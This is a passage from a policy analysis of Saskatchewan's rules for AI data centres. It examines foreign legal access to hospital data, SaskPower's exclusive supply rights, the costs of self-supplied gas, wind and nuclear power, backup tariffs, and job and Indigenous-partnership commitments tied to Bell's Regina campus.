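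The prosecutor would get only what CoreWeave still had, which might be little if the service deleted each chart as soon as it returned the summary. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should also seek an organisation's data from the organisation itself, where practical, before turning to its cloud provider. For a Canadian hospital, that would normally mean using the treaty. A US warrant for a Regina hospital's charts is therefore unlikely. But the hospital would be relying on a prosecutor's restraint and a supplier's deletion settings, rather than on the protection of Canadian law that Harrison promised.

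The hospital might instead use a Canadian-run service. *Inside Bell's all-Canadian plan to power the country's AI future* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes how a group of companies led by Bell might provide one. Toronto's Cohere would supply software that runs AI models on the cloud service of Vancouver's Buzz. ThinkOn would store the data, and Hypertec and Celestica would make the hardware. The whole system would run inside a Bell data centre.

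If none of the companies that can open the hospital's files is under US jurisdiction, the prosecutor cannot serve any of them with a US order. The request has to go through the Canadian government and a Canadian judge. In practice, the hospital would have the protection of Canadian law because of who runs the service.

A Canadian company can still be within the reach of US courts. Several members of Bell's group do most of their business abroad, and BCE bought Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the northwestern United States, in 2025. Owning an American subsidiary gives a prosecutor an argument they would not have against a company with no American business, but it doesn't automatically expose the parent's Canadian data, because the subsidiary may have no access to it.

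The first phase is fully leased, so the hospital may not be able to buy an all-Canadian service there. The government's March announcement suggests that customers' workloads would use both Bell's and its tenants' computing platforms, with storage in "Bell's sovereign AI cloud". Bell would then hold the hospital's archive, while Cerebras's machines processed individual charts. A warrant served on Cerebras could reach any copies and logs that Cerebras controlled, but not the archive. Bell could reduce the exposure further by running the machines itself and denying Cerebras access to them, but it has not published any contract term that provides for this.

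### What control of the site is good for

A defender of the policy could accept all of this and reply that being cut off from American technology is a greater danger than disclosure. In an October 2025 speech, Bibic said Canadian leaders had a duty "to ensure that no one can turn Canada off", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bell CEO Says Canada’s AI Sovereignty a National Security Issue* (2025). In Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, described the same fear as a "kill switch scenario", in which Washington decides that Canada is no longer an ally and orders American technology companies to stop working with it. The CLOUD Act only compels disclosure, so it doesn't give Washington this power, but sanctions or export controls might.

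Canadian ownership of the building helps much more here. An American landlord might have to obey an order to cut off its Canadian tenants, and encryption would not keep their servers running without electricity. A Canadian landlord could keep the power, cooling and fibre in service for any Canadian-run machines on the site. These also take the longest to replace. A power supply for hundreds of megawatts can take years to build, while a new operator could install servers in months if it could get them.

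A Canadian landlord can also use its lease to reserve space for Canadian users, or to take back megawatts from a tenant that stops serving them. An American landlord could sign the same lease, but the US government might be able to stop it from carrying out the terms. Saskatchewan could require such clauses before approving a project.

This is a good reason to prefer Canadian landlords, and a better one than the claim about Canadian laws. The Bell campus shows its limits, though. Hemmadi found a securities filing in which Cerebras disclosed a Canadian data centre lease worth US$2.2 billion over ten years, signed the same month as the Bell announcement. Bell would not comment on contract details. If that is the Sherwood lease, Bell may have little freedom to give the space to another tenant before the late 2030s, unless it kept a right to do so.

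Dependence on foreign-owned servers is a harder problem. If CoreWeave and Cerebras switched off their servers, Bell would have a powered building full of equipment it did not own and might not be able to restart. Replacements would mostly use American chip designs. MacMillan, in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, argues that new export restrictions could hurt Canadian data centres wherever they are located, because Canada depends on foreign chips.

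Canadian control of the site offers the most protection in a dispute with a single supplier, which Bell could eventually replace. In a dispute with the US government, it would keep Canadian-run machines working until they wore out. That could still give a hospital several years of service if such machines were already installed at the site.

Beveridge proposed rules that would secure this in advance by specifying what a landlord must provide, whatever its nationality. He wanted the province to set a minimum share of capacity for Canadian users and to require an auditable record of where data goes. That share would have to stay reserved when tenants changed, and an operator outside US corporate jurisdiction would run part of it.

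### Ottawa's test of the ultimate parent

Ottawa's planned test for suppliers of sovereign cloud services is stricter than Saskatchewan's ownership principle. Shared Services Canada, the department that runs federal computer systems, published the test on CanadaBuys after consulting suppliers. Under the first minimum condition, suppliers must process, transmit and store Canada's data only within Canada. The second extends the test of foreign orders to foreign laws in general. It applies to both the supplier and its ultimate parent, unless Canada has consented in writing.

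CoreWeave and Cerebras would fail the second condition, as would a Canadian subsidiary of an American cloud company, even if all its staff and servers were in Regina. Bell's position is less certain because of BCE's American business. Bell couldn't enter the main competition in any case, since Ottawa plans to admit only small and medium-sized businesses, which Statistics Canada defines as those with fewer than 500 employees.

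The federal standard also has a drafting problem. In describing what bidders must prove, the notice refers to "any executive order or equivalent legal instrument" that a foreign government has issued. Courts issue CLOUD Act warrants under a statute, so a bidder with American ties might argue that no such instrument applied to it yet, although the broader condition about foreign laws would still cover it. The final tender documents would have to settle which wording governs.

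A strict standard also leaves few suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *What Does a Sovereign Cloud Really Mean* counted eight cloud companies approved for Canadian government use, seven of them American. It suggested European companies such as France's OVHcloud as one way to reduce exposure to the CLOUD Act. Saskatchewan's ownership principle would count against OVHcloud as an applicant, but a Canadian company that leased its data centre only to American tenants would satisfy it.

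Ottawa limits the cost by keeping its sovereign purchases separate from its other cloud contracts. Saskatchewan could similarly apply the federal standard only to capacity that a landlord advertises as sovereign. The American tenants could then stay, and Bell would have to show who runs the machines it sells to Canadian hospitals and who else can log in to them. If the province applied the standard to whole buildings, it would have to turn away projects like Bell's first phase, along with the investment they bring.

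## The requirement that data centres supply their own power

An applicant that qualifies as Canadian must still secure its own electricity, so that it neither strains the grid nor uses up power for export. As Blakes summarises the written principle, a company must "develop or arrange for" its own generation capacity. This is looser than Harrison's demand that companies pay for their own generation and keep it behind the fence.

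A company could arrange for generation by contracting with a wind farm 200 kilometres away and paying SaskPower to carry the power. Harrison's version would rule that out because it requires the plant to be on site. A site the size of Bell's has room for a gas plant but not for a large wind farm, so the reading officials adopt will also largely determine the fuel.

The principle also doesn't specify how much power a company must supply. A company could build enough wind turbines to match its annual consumption and still draw 300 MW from SaskPower on a calm January evening. To avoid straining the grid, officials would need a rule covering the hour of the year when supply is tightest, and they have published nothing that specific.

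### SaskPower's exclusive right

Section 38 of *The Power Corporation Act* (Government of Saskatchewan, 1978) gives SaskPower the exclusive right to "supply, transmit, distribute and sell electrical energy" in areas it already served on 1 January 1958 and in areas that had no supplier on that date. SaskPower can allow others to do these things on any terms it considers advisable, but its consent must be express and in writing. Section 38 sets no criteria for giving consent and does not require SaskPower to publish the terms.

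Generating electricity is not on the list of exclusive rights, and lawyers have drawn different conclusions from that. Mondaq's *SaskPower Releases 2018-19 Annual Report* argued that companies can generate power for their own use as long as they do nothing that section 38 prohibits. The Saskatchewan law firm Procido LLP took a stricter view in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding The Power Corporation Act (Saskatchewan)*, first published in 2022, which said that any project behind the fence needs a waiver from SaskPower.

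The Act's definitions favour the stricter view for a large plant. They define both transmission and distribution to include carrying power over lines "for a person's own use". The legislature added those definitions in 2004, and the minister told a committee of the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan (2004) that they clarified a right SaskPower already had. A few years earlier, the oil and gas company Nexen had built a mile and a half of line to extend its own network, which carried power it bought from SaskPower. According to the law firm Harper Grey, an inspector refused to let Nexen switch the extension on because it contravened section 38, although both sides agreed that the line was safe.

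The disagreement hardly matters for most data centres. A landlord that runs a power plant for its tenants is supplying electricity to other companies, and so is a specialist that builds the plant and sells its output to the landlord. On a plain reading, both arrangements need consent even if generating power for one's own use does not.

SaskPower can disconnect anyone who supplies power without its consent. It must normally give written notice and allow 30 days for a reply, but it can act immediately if it thinks the public interest requires it. The company can appeal to a judge. Disconnection would not affect a site that has no grid connection, but the Act also allows SaskPower to take any other action it considers necessary. Few banks would lend a billion dollars against a plant whose right to operate was in doubt, and Procido warns that a project without a waiver may fail to get financing.

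There is no public sign that the law has changed since August 2026. paNOW's *Senior care, MAID and AI* (2026) reports that the government's throne speech of 27 October promised several laws, including one against the misuse of AI, but it mentions no change to SaskPower's rights. Blakes had asked whether the government might relax the consent requirement. The government could do so without a new statute, because the Act allows regulations that treat SaskPower as having consented to whole categories of supplier. It had never made any such regulations when Procido wrote.

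SaskPower answers to Harrison, so it is unlikely to refuse consent to a project he wants. The way it gives consent is a greater concern. In *The AI Data Centre-Driven Privatization of SaskPower Is Underway*, the political writer Tammy Robert (2026) objects that the province is letting private companies into power generation through confidential waivers, with no debate in the legislature and no independent regulator. She calls this privatisation, which is a stretch because SaskPower never owned the plants, but she is right about the secrecy. A company deciding whether to apply can't look up the terms an earlier applicant received.

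### What earlier private plants could do

Most private generators in the province sell their output to SaskPower. Steel Reef, a gas processing company, will generate power at five of its sites by burning gas produced alongside oil. SaskPower has agreed to buy up to 25 MW from each site, according to its *Steel Reef Cogeneration Project*. An older gas-fired power plant at the Cory potash mine near Saskatoon has a capacity of 234 MW and can send its steam to the mine. SaskPower's *Cory Cogeneration Station* describes the plant as a joint venture in which the private company ATCO held half.

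The Bethune potash mine north-west of Regina is a closer precedent. Its owner, K+S, is adding three gas turbines to a plant near the mine, which will provide power and steam for the mine and electricity for the grid. SaskPower (2026) announced in February that it would buy the electricity supplied to the grid. A data centre might want a similar arrangement that lets it both run on its own gas generation and sell power to SaskPower.

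K+S will also buy solar power from a 32 MW plant owned by a company of the George Gordon First Nation. SaskPower carries the electricity over its own lines under its Renewable Access Service, described in *100% Indigenous-owned solar project to supply K+S Bethune mine site* (SaskPower, 2025). The service lets large industrial customers negotiate a price with an independent producer of their choice.

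The Bethune projects weaken Robert's claim that private producers in Saskatchewan have only ever been allowed to sell to SaskPower. Her point about size is stronger. A gas plant big enough to run a 300 MW data centre without the grid would have about twice Cory's capacity, and its main customer would be a private company.

SaskPower's ordinary procedure for customers who generate their own power and send none to the grid covers projects under 1 MW. Larger projects must go through a separate process for transmission connections, according to SaskPower's *Non-Export Self Generation*. A site with no grid connection doesn't need a connection study, but SaskPower's *Non-Export Self-Generation FAQs* warn that its owner is fully responsible for its power supply.

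### A 300 MW applicant in numbers

Suppose a company wants its own gas plant to supply all the power for a data centre the size of Bell's first phase, which would use 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year at full load.

A plant of exactly 300 MW would not be enough, because generators break down and need maintenance. Suppose the company buys 50 MW units, each out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the plant would fall short of 300 MW.

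| Units installed | Total capacity | Hours a year below 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 MW | About 2,300 |
| 7 | 350 MW | About 390 |
| 8 | 400 MW | About 50 |
| 9 | 450 MW | About 6 |
| 10 | 500 MW | About half an hour |

Data centre operators usually promise their customers less than an hour of downtime a year, so this company would need ten units, or 500 MW of plant for a load of 300 MW. It could build fewer if its tenants could reduce their power use when supply ran short. With eight units, the shortfall would exceed 50 MW for only about three hours a year, and a tenant that was training a model could slow down to cover smaller shortfalls. A tenant whose customers need instant answers from a finished model would be less able to do this.

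The calculation leaves out failures that affect every generator at once. If the gas pipeline fails or the intake valves freeze in a cold snap, having ten generators instead of six doesn't help. The site would still need stored fuel, batteries or a grid connection for such outages.

Gas plants have recently been expensive to build in Saskatchewan. Your West Central's *SaskPower seeking 3.9% rate increases in 2026 and 2027* lists the costs of SaskPower's last three large ones. Chinook, which opened in 2019, cost $605 million, and Great Plains cost $825 million in 2024. SaskPower expects to spend $1.7 billion on the 370 MW Aspen plant near Lanigan. At Aspen's cost of about $4.6 million per megawatt, 400 MW would cost $1.8 billion and 500 MW $2.3 billion.

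Either figure is more than Bell expected to spend on the whole first phase of its campus. Small engines or turbines might cost a company less per megawatt than Aspen is costing SaskPower, but they burn more fuel. CKOM put the cost of the gas plant that will power Meta's planned data centre in Alberta at $4.6 billion.

An efficient combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat of its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, burns about 7 gigajoules of gas for each megawatt-hour, while simpler turbines burn about 9.5. Running the data centre at full load for a year would take between 18 million and 25 million gigajoules. The lower figure is about what 180,000 houses would use at 100 gigajoules each. Every extra dollar per gigajoule would add $18 million to $25 million to the company's annual costs.

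Burning a gigajoule of natural gas releases about 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard emission factor. The data centre would therefore emit about 0.9 million tonnes a year with a combined-cycle plant, or 1.3 million with simpler turbines. Leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the climate effect. A coal plant would emit two to three times as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity, so the gas plant compares well with the refurbished coal units, but it would still add emissions compared with not building it.

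### Which plants could be ready, and when

Companies that want to open a data centre before the 2030s will most likely choose gas. Small turbines and piston engines are the quickest to install, and an owner can add them in stages as each data hall fills. Large turbines are harder to get because by 2025 their manufacturers had taken orders for several years ahead, and a plant then needs about three years of construction. The dates below are rough estimates for a project that wins approval in early 2027.

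| Option | Plant for a steady 300 MW | Possible start | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines or engines | 400 to 500 MW | 2029 | High fuel use |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | Two large units, or one with backup | 2031 to 2032 | Waiting time for turbines |
| Wind with batteries | At least 750 MW of wind, plus storage | About 2030 | Calm spells of several days |
| Small modular reactors | Two units, or one with backup | Mid-2030s or later | Cost and licensing |

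Wind turbines on good prairie sites produce about 40% of their maximum output over a year, so 750 MW of turbines would match the data centre's annual consumption. Solar panels produce less than half as much per megawatt installed, so the company would need around 1,700 MW of them, more than fifty times the capacity of the plant that will serve the Bethune mine.

Storage is the harder part. Covering three windless days would take 21,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost about $6.5 billion at an assumed $300 per kilowatt-hour. That is nearly three times the cost of ten gas units, and it excludes the wind turbines. Batteries make more sense for covering a few minutes or hours, such as the time it takes to start a spare generator.

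A mixture of wind and gas is more practical. If the company built 300 MW of wind alongside its gas plant, the data centre could use almost all the turbines' power, and gas consumption would fall by up to 40%. The company would still have to pay for all the gas units, because the data centre would need them on calm evenings. This would depend on the looser reading of the own-power principle, since the turbines would probably be far from the data centre.

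Small modular reactors are nuclear reactors built largely in factories. SaskPower has chosen the BWRX-300 design, which produces up to about 300 MW per unit. Blakes suggests that two or more reactors could provide the steady supply a data centre needs. A single reactor would match the load in this example almost exactly but would leave the site without power whenever it stopped for refuelling.

No applicant can plan on a reactor soon. SaskPower hoped to have its first unit between 2034 and 2036, according to Electricity Forum. The same article listed Ontario's first BWRX-300 as expected in 2028, but by the time Ontario approved construction in May 2025, the date had moved to 2030. Ontario budgeted $20.9 billion for four units, or more than $5 billion each. A data centre company could build a gas plant now and hope to connect to a reactor later, but it would then have to pay for both or find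 a buyer for the gas plant.

### Emission rules for a plant behind the fence

A gas plant that serves only its own site may face lighter federal limits than one that feeds the grid. Canada's 2018 regulations on gas-fired electricity apply to units that sell a substantial share of their output to the grid, so a plant that sold nothing would probably not be covered. The regulations allow a new turbine of more than 150 MW to emit 420 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour and a smaller one 550, limits that modern plants can meet.

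The Clean Electricity Regulations, which Ottawa published in December 2024, are much stricter. From 2035 they hold a new gas plant to an annual limit based on 65 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour, less than a fifth of what an efficient plant emits. To comply, an owner would have to capture most of the emissions, run the plant only occasionally or buy offsets for part of the excess. These regulations are also aimed at power for the grid. They don't cover a plant with no grid connection, and a connected site that exports no more power than it imports may also be exempt from the limit.

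Harrison's demand that companies generate their power on site could therefore steer them towards the arrangement with the weakest emission limits. A company that later wanted to sell surplus power to SaskPower would have to check whether those sales brought its plant under the federal rules. The rules may not last as long as the plant. In November 2025 Ottawa agreed to suspend the Clean Electricity Regulations in Alberta as part of a wider deal on energy and carbon pricing, and Saskatchewan's government has opposed the regulations from the start.

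Saskatchewan's own carbon-pricing system charges large industrial emitters for emissions above a standard set for each industry, but the province suspended the charge from 1 April 2025. For the plant in this example, every $10 per tonne charged on its full emissions would cost at least $9 million a year, although such systems normally exempt part of them. A lender would have to consider that cost over the plant's whole life, whatever the charge was when it opened.

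The size of the plant can also trigger federal environmental review. Ottawa's 2019 list of projects subject to the Impact Assessment Act includes new fossil-fuelled power plants of 200 MW or more, but not data centres. A 300 MW data centre would therefore have to enter the review process if it built its own gas plant, but that item would not require a review if it used grid power.

### What other customers may still pay

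Premier Scott Moe promised in September that families would not pay to power Bell's planned expansion (paNOW, *Premier Moe says Sask. families won’t pay to power Bell’s planned AI*, 2026). The own-power rule removes the largest costs that a new data centre could impose on other customers, because SaskPower doesn't have to build a plant or buy fuel for it. If the tenants leave after ten years, the plant's owner bears the loss, not the public.

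Relying on the grid for backup could bring back much of the cost that self-supply avoids. Procido found that most behind-the-fence projects in Saskatchewan have to stay connected to the grid, partly for backup power. SaskPower must then be ready to serve a data centre when the centre's own plant fails. In *Review of SaskPower Capacity Reservation Service (CRS) Rates*, a consultant's report for the utility, Todd (2020) concluded that guaranteed backup requires as much SaskPower capacity as full service would.

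On that reasoning, SaskPower would have to plan for as much capacity to serve a data centre with its own 300 MW plant and 300 MW of guaranteed backup as it does for Bell's first phase. SaskPower would use less fuel but would still need as many power stations. Todd allowed for an exception if many customers had their own generators. The generators would be unlikely to fail all at once, so SaskPower could keep less capacity in reserve than the total it had promised.

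SaskPower has a special tariff for supplying backup power to customers who generate their own. Ordinary rates recover part of the cost of power stations through the price of each kilowatt-hour, but these customers buy few kilowatt-hours. The backup tariff instead recovers that cost through a monthly charge for reserved capacity. Without it, other customers would have to cover the difference, according to SaskPower's *2019-20 Capacity Reservation Service Rate Review*.

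SaskPower's *Customer-Owned Transformation Rates* lists the charge as $17.821 a month for each kilovolt-ampere, a unit close to a kilowatt, for customers on high-voltage lines. Reserving enough for a 300 MW data centre would cost about $64 million a year, even if its own plant never failed. Buying all its power from SaskPower at the standard rate would cost the data centre about $208 million a year.

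The tariff has a gap, though, because customers who generate from renewable sources can stay on the ordinary rate, where the monthly capacity charge is about a third lower. SaskPower counts flare gas, which oil producers burn off as waste, as renewable for this purpose. A data centre that relied on wind would need grid power whenever the wind dropped, yet it would pay less than one with a gas plant to reserve the same capacity. By Todd's reasoning, other customers would pay the difference.

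A company can avoid most of the backup charge by reserving little or no backup power. SaskPower then doesn't guarantee it service and may install equipment that limits how much power it can draw. Todd warned that some customers might reserve too little because they expected the utility to have spare power anyway. The province could prevent this by requiring each data centre to show that it can get through an outage of its own plant without the grid, but the six principles include no such requirement.

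Supplying gas may also create costs for others. If SaskEnergy lays a high-pressure pipeline to a data centre that closes early, SaskEnergy's other customers may have to pay off the rest of its cost, unless the data centre company has paid in advance or signed a long contract. One plant would have little effect on gas prices, because it would burn about 50,000 gigajoules a day, roughly a quarter of one per cent of western Canada's production. If the more than 30 applications in the queue led to 3,000 MW of gas plants, that share would approach 3%, enough to affect prices if pipelines or wells were already at their limits.

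The rule also adds a cost that will not appear on customers' bills. SaskPower can share its spare plants among all its customers, but a separate data centre has to buy its own. If the applicant in the example borrowed $2.3 billion at 8% and repaid it over 25 years, it would owe about $215 million a year before buying any gas, which is more than the $208 million it would pay for a full supply at SaskPower's standard rate. Todd observed that a new private plant usually costs more than the utility saves by not serving its owner.

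Harrison's argument that a customer as large as Bell could help hold down power costs doesn't apply to these applicants. A data centre that runs its own plant contributes to the grid's fixed costs only through whatever it pays for backup. The rule protects other customers from a bad deal with a data centre, but it also rules out a deal that would benefit them. Caution is defensible, but the province could have offered grid power at a price that covered the full cost of new plants, which is close to what Beveridge proposed in Policy Options.

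### The rate increases of 2026 and 2027

The requirement that data centres supply their own power came too late to affect the rate increases SaskPower's customers already face. SaskPower's *2026 and 2027 rate increases* sets out two rises of 3.9%, on 1 February 2026 and 1 February 2027, for a total of about 8%. Each would add about $5 a month to the average household's bill and $11 to the average farm's.

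The money is for record capital spending and rising fuel and operating costs. SaskPower (2026) named the coal plants, transmission and distribution lines, and grid modernisation as the main investments. SaskPower (2026) reported in June that it spent $1.8 billion on the provincial system in the 2025-26 financial year. Harrison has argued that replacing the coal units with new gas plants would have required much higher rate increases. The framework now requires data centre companies to pay for the kind of plant he considered too expensive for the public.

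The Saskatchewan Rate Review Panel, which advises the government on such increases, published its report on 28 August 2026, the day after Harrison announced the framework. It supported the 2026 increase, which was already in force, but put off its advice on 2027 until SaskPower supplied new financial information, due by 2 November (Liebenberg, 2026, *Opposition critical of provincial government after release of SaskPower rate application report*). CJME reported that the panel told customers to prepare for a 2027 increase 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher than SaskPower had proposed. That would make it between 5.4% and 6.4%. The provincial cabinet makes the final decision.

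## Jobs, local partnerships and operating experience

A data centre with its own power plant costs other electricity customers little, but it may employ few people once construction ends. The framework's third principle requires a project to bring significant investment and jobs and to involve local partners. Blakes notes that the government wants to give priority to local labour, products and skills but has set no minimum for any of them. An applicant can't tell from the framework whether 50 jobs would be enough for a 100 MW project, how long the jobs must last, or whether a supplier from Manitoba counts as local.

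### Three to five jobs per megawatt

When reporters asked what "significant" meant, Harrison pointed to the Bell campus. He said it would create three to five jobs per megawatt, counting projected spinoffs, and that this would probably be the benchmark for later proposals, although officials would judge each on its merits. (CJME wrote "megawatt hour", a unit of energy, but the figure only makes sense per megawatt.)

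The benchmark seems to come from the job forecast the Government of Saskatchewan published in March. The government expected more than 800 construction jobs, at least 80 permanent jobs and about 750 spinoff jobs, or 1,630 in all. The table shows these numbers divided by the first phase's 300 MW.

| Jobs counted | Number | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 1,630 | 5.4 |
| Construction and permanent | 880 | 2.9 |
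| Permanent only | 80 | 0.27 |

Harrison's range roughly matches the first two rows. The permanent jobs alone come to less than a tenth of its lower end.

Adding construction jobs to permanent ones is misleading, because construction jobs may last two years and permanent ones 25. Person-years are a fairer measure. Over those periods, 800 builders would work 1,600 person-years and 80 permanent employees would work 2,000. The construction forecast is plausible, since *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes about five person-years of construction labour per megawatt, or about 1,500 for a site of this size.

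CSIS assumes that building each megawatt of new generation takes another six person-years. At that rate, the 400 to 500 MW gas plant that a self-powered data centre of Bell's size might need would take 2,400 to 3,000 person-years to build, more than the data centre itself. Factory-built turbines would probably need less labour on site. Even so, the own-power rule should make it easier for later applicants to reach three jobs per megawatt, mostly through temporary jobs.

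Bell's forecast of 80 permanent jobs is also credible. Longo and Hurlbert cite a 2025 study of US data centres that found 0.15 to 0.35 full-time operating jobs per megawatt. That would be 45 to 105 jobs at a 300 MW site. The most automated campuses above 100 MW can run with 20 to 30 people.

Smaller data centres usually need more staff per megawatt, because even a 5 MW site needs guards and technicians at night, and keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. This may explain why forecasts are higher for Utah, where existing data centres average only 19 MW. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) projects 2,000 to 3,250 permanent jobs there by 2030, or 0.6 to 0.9 jobs per megawatt even if all of the roughly 3,500 MW in its inventory were running by then.

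No large data centre is likely to employ three permanent staff per megawatt. If officials applied the benchmark to permanent jobs alone, they would have to reject nearly every applicant, including Bell. An applicant can meet it with temporary construction jobs and an optimistic forecast if officials accept any mixture of jobs.

Harrison's benchmark also fits Bell's first phase better than the projects it will apply to. He spoke of jobs per megawatt of "power allocation", a reasonable way to compare customers competing for SaskPower's scarce capacity. But new data centres must bring their own power, so the province has less reason to care how many people they employ per megawatt.

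### The 750 spinoff jobs

Spinoff jobs make up almost half of the government's total, and without them the Bell campus would fall just short of three jobs per megawatt. Longo and Hurlbert object that nobody has defined or substantiated the spinoff jobs. They add that even 750 jobs would be modest for the public resources involved, and that other kinds of development employ more people per dollar.

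In Policy Options, Beveridge reports that Bell expected "as many as 750 additional community jobs", based on unspecified industry research. The government added this upper estimate to the other two figures and called the total "a minimum of 1630 jobs overall".

Economists often calculate spinoffs from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. They follow a dollar of construction spending to the concrete supplier, then to that company's suppliers, and convert the total into jobs. Bell Canada's *Building Canada's AI economy* bases its projections for the company's whole network on Statistics Canada multipliers of this kind. The method usually doesn't account for whether the workers would have had jobs anyway. If Regina is short of electricians, a data centre may hire them away from other building sites.

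The results also depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Sage Policy Group's *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development* (2025) forecast that building a 300 MW data centre in Maryland would "support" more than 4,800 jobs, excluding permanent staff. That is 16 jobs per megawatt, three times the figure for the Bell campus. A Saskatchewan applicant could use a similar study to meet Harrison's benchmark without hiring any more people.

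Studies of what happened after data centres opened are more useful than forecasts. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares US labour markets that received their first large data centre with markets that didn't. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, or roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, but wages didn't change. It would be surprising if the Bell campus created 830 lasting jobs (80 on site and 750 elsewhere), even though it is much larger than most data centres and could have a bigger effect.

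Business groups reply that a data centre's own jobs are not the main benefit. The Greater Saskatoon Chamber of Commerce (2026) compared a data centre to a highway that takes ore from a mine to market, with the lasting jobs at the mine. But a mine needs a road nearby, whereas a Saskatoon software company can rent processors in Quebec or Texas over a fibre line. Longo and Hurlbert make a similar point about universities, whose researchers don't get computing time just because a data centre is next door. The highway argument would be stronger if Bell reserved cheap capacity for Saskatchewan users, but it has announced no such terms.

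### Minimums and local content

Twenty-three American states set a minimum number of jobs for data centres that receive tax breaks, from five in Maryland to 100 in Massachusetts, according to Hiatt's *Data Center Growth*, an August 2026 presentation for Utah legislators. In Illinois, 22 of 27 subsidised data centres created exactly 20 jobs, the legal minimum. A minimum in Saskatchewan might therefore add few jobs beyond those companies already planned, but it would make their forecasts binding. At least 11 states also have pay requirements, and Nevada wants its residents to make up half of the construction workforce.

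A local-content rule would need a definition of "local". Bell Canada's *Bell Engages Saskatchewan Contractors for Early Phases of 300MW AI Data Centre* (2026) named eight firms, seven with addresses in Regina or Saskatoon. One of these, the piling contractor Soletanche Bachy, belongs to the French group Vinci. Another, Amrize, is the former North American business of the Swiss cement maker Holcim. Both would fail a test based on ownership but might pass one based on workers, since they may employ Saskatchewan crews. The eighth firm makes building components in Brandon, Manitoba.

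Bell said a "significant portion" of construction spending would go to Saskatchewan businesses and workers but gave no percentage. A percentage would be hard to interpret without the total it was based on. For example, $1 billion of work for provincial firms would be about 60% of Bell's own spending but only 8% of the $12 billion total, which includes the tenants' hardware.

The government may have avoided a fixed share partly for legal reasons. Under the New West Partnership, Saskatchewan has agreed with Manitoba, Alberta and British Columbia not to discriminate against their businesses and workers. A quota that excluded the Brandon factory could lead to a complaint. Requiring companies to advertise contracts locally and report where they spend their money would carry less risk.

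### The agreement with George Gordon First Nation

The province considers Indigenous participation "key to the development of future data centre projects", CJME reported. It cites Bell's work with George Gordon First Nation as the example. But participation is not a separate principle in the framework, and the government has not said whether a training programme is enough or whether it expects contracts or part-ownership.

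The public record of the Bell partnership contains more plans than obligations:

| Subject | What has been announced | Published binding terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training and hiring | A signed memorandum, and a joint committee that first met in April 2026 | None |
| Contracting | The First Nation's development company will manage site services | No value or target |
| Waste heat | "Advanced discussions" | None |
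| Ownership | No stake | None |

The site services work is the most concrete item. Construction Owners' *Bell expands Canada AI infrastructure with Bird Construction partnership in Saskatchewan* reports that George Gordon Developments, the First Nation's business arm, will do the work and support Indigenous contracting and training. The joint committee also covers education partnerships with the province's colleges and universities. Those are at an early stage too. In June, Longo and Hurlbert described the agreements as still under negotiation, with no public details on funding or governance.

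Bell's waste heat could in principle warm nearby university campuses and a development that George Gordon Developments is leading just north of the site. At full load, the first phase would release about 9.5 million gigajoules a year, equal to the energy in the gas that 95,000 houses use. But heat from computer cooling is usually too cool for older radiators, so the system would probably need heat pumps as well as pipes, and there would be little use for the heat in summer. Somebody would also have to pay for the equipment and provide backup heat in case a tenant leaves. Longo and Hurlbert want a public agreement on scale, cost-sharing and performance before anyone counts the heat as a benefit.

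Beveridge argues that an ownership stake should be the default. His example is Cedar LNG, a gas export project in British Columbia in which the Haisla Nation owns 50.1%. Ownership would give a First Nation a share of profits for as long as the project ran, while a workforce agreement is worth most during construction. Ownership would also expose the First Nation to losses if tenants left. A share in the power plant might be a safer investment than one in the data centre, if the plant could also sell to SaskPower. George Gordon already has this kind of experience through the solar plant that will supply the Bethune mine.

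### What the public should get in return

Bell's Mirko Bibic insists that no public funds will go into building the data centre. Beveridge doesn't dispute that, but he thinks the province should have secured a guaranteed return on the power lines, fibre and pipeline that its Crown corporations are contributing.

Beveridge compares the deal with the one for BHP's Jansen potash mine, another 300 MW customer. He says the Jansen agreements include binding rules on employment and procurement, a structured Indigenous partnership and defined royalties. He would apply similar terms to every project that depends on Crown infrastructure and exceeds a set number of megawatts. Each company would commit to measurable minimums for jobs and local purchasing, pay penalties if it missed them, and pay a higher power rate as its investment matured.

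Beveridge believes Saskatchewan got its terms from BHP because BHP needed power, but that can't be the only reason. BHP also needed the potash, which it can't move to Alberta, and companies that mine the province's potash owe royalties whatever power they use. Bell could have built elsewhere, so the province had less leverage with it. Beveridge concedes that the alternative might have been no deal. But Bibic named power as the main reason for choosing Saskatchewan, which suggests the province could have asked for firmer promises.

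A company that builds its own power plant under the own-power rule takes less from the Crown corporations, so the public has a weaker claim to a return and the province has less to withhold. But private electricity supply still needs SaskPower's consent, and the government could use that consent to make job and purchasing commitments enforceable without waiting for a new law. It could also write those commitments into contracts for gas pipelines or backup power.

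### Proven operators "in the telecom space"

Harrison's fourth principle calls for "proven and experienced operators in the telecom space", as Cairns quoted him. According to Blakes, the written framework is looser, referring to reliable and stable proponents without specifying years of experience, a minimum size or relevant industries.

Screening applicants makes sense because companies announce many data centres that they build slowly or never build. Hiatt's presentation cites an estimate that 60% of the US capacity planned for 2027 had not broken ground by April 2026. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, warns that utilities and their customers could end up paying for power infrastructure if the expected demand doesn't appear. Saskatchewan's own-power rule shifts most of that risk to the applicant, but an abandoned project could still leave a rural municipality with a half-built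 site on former farmland.

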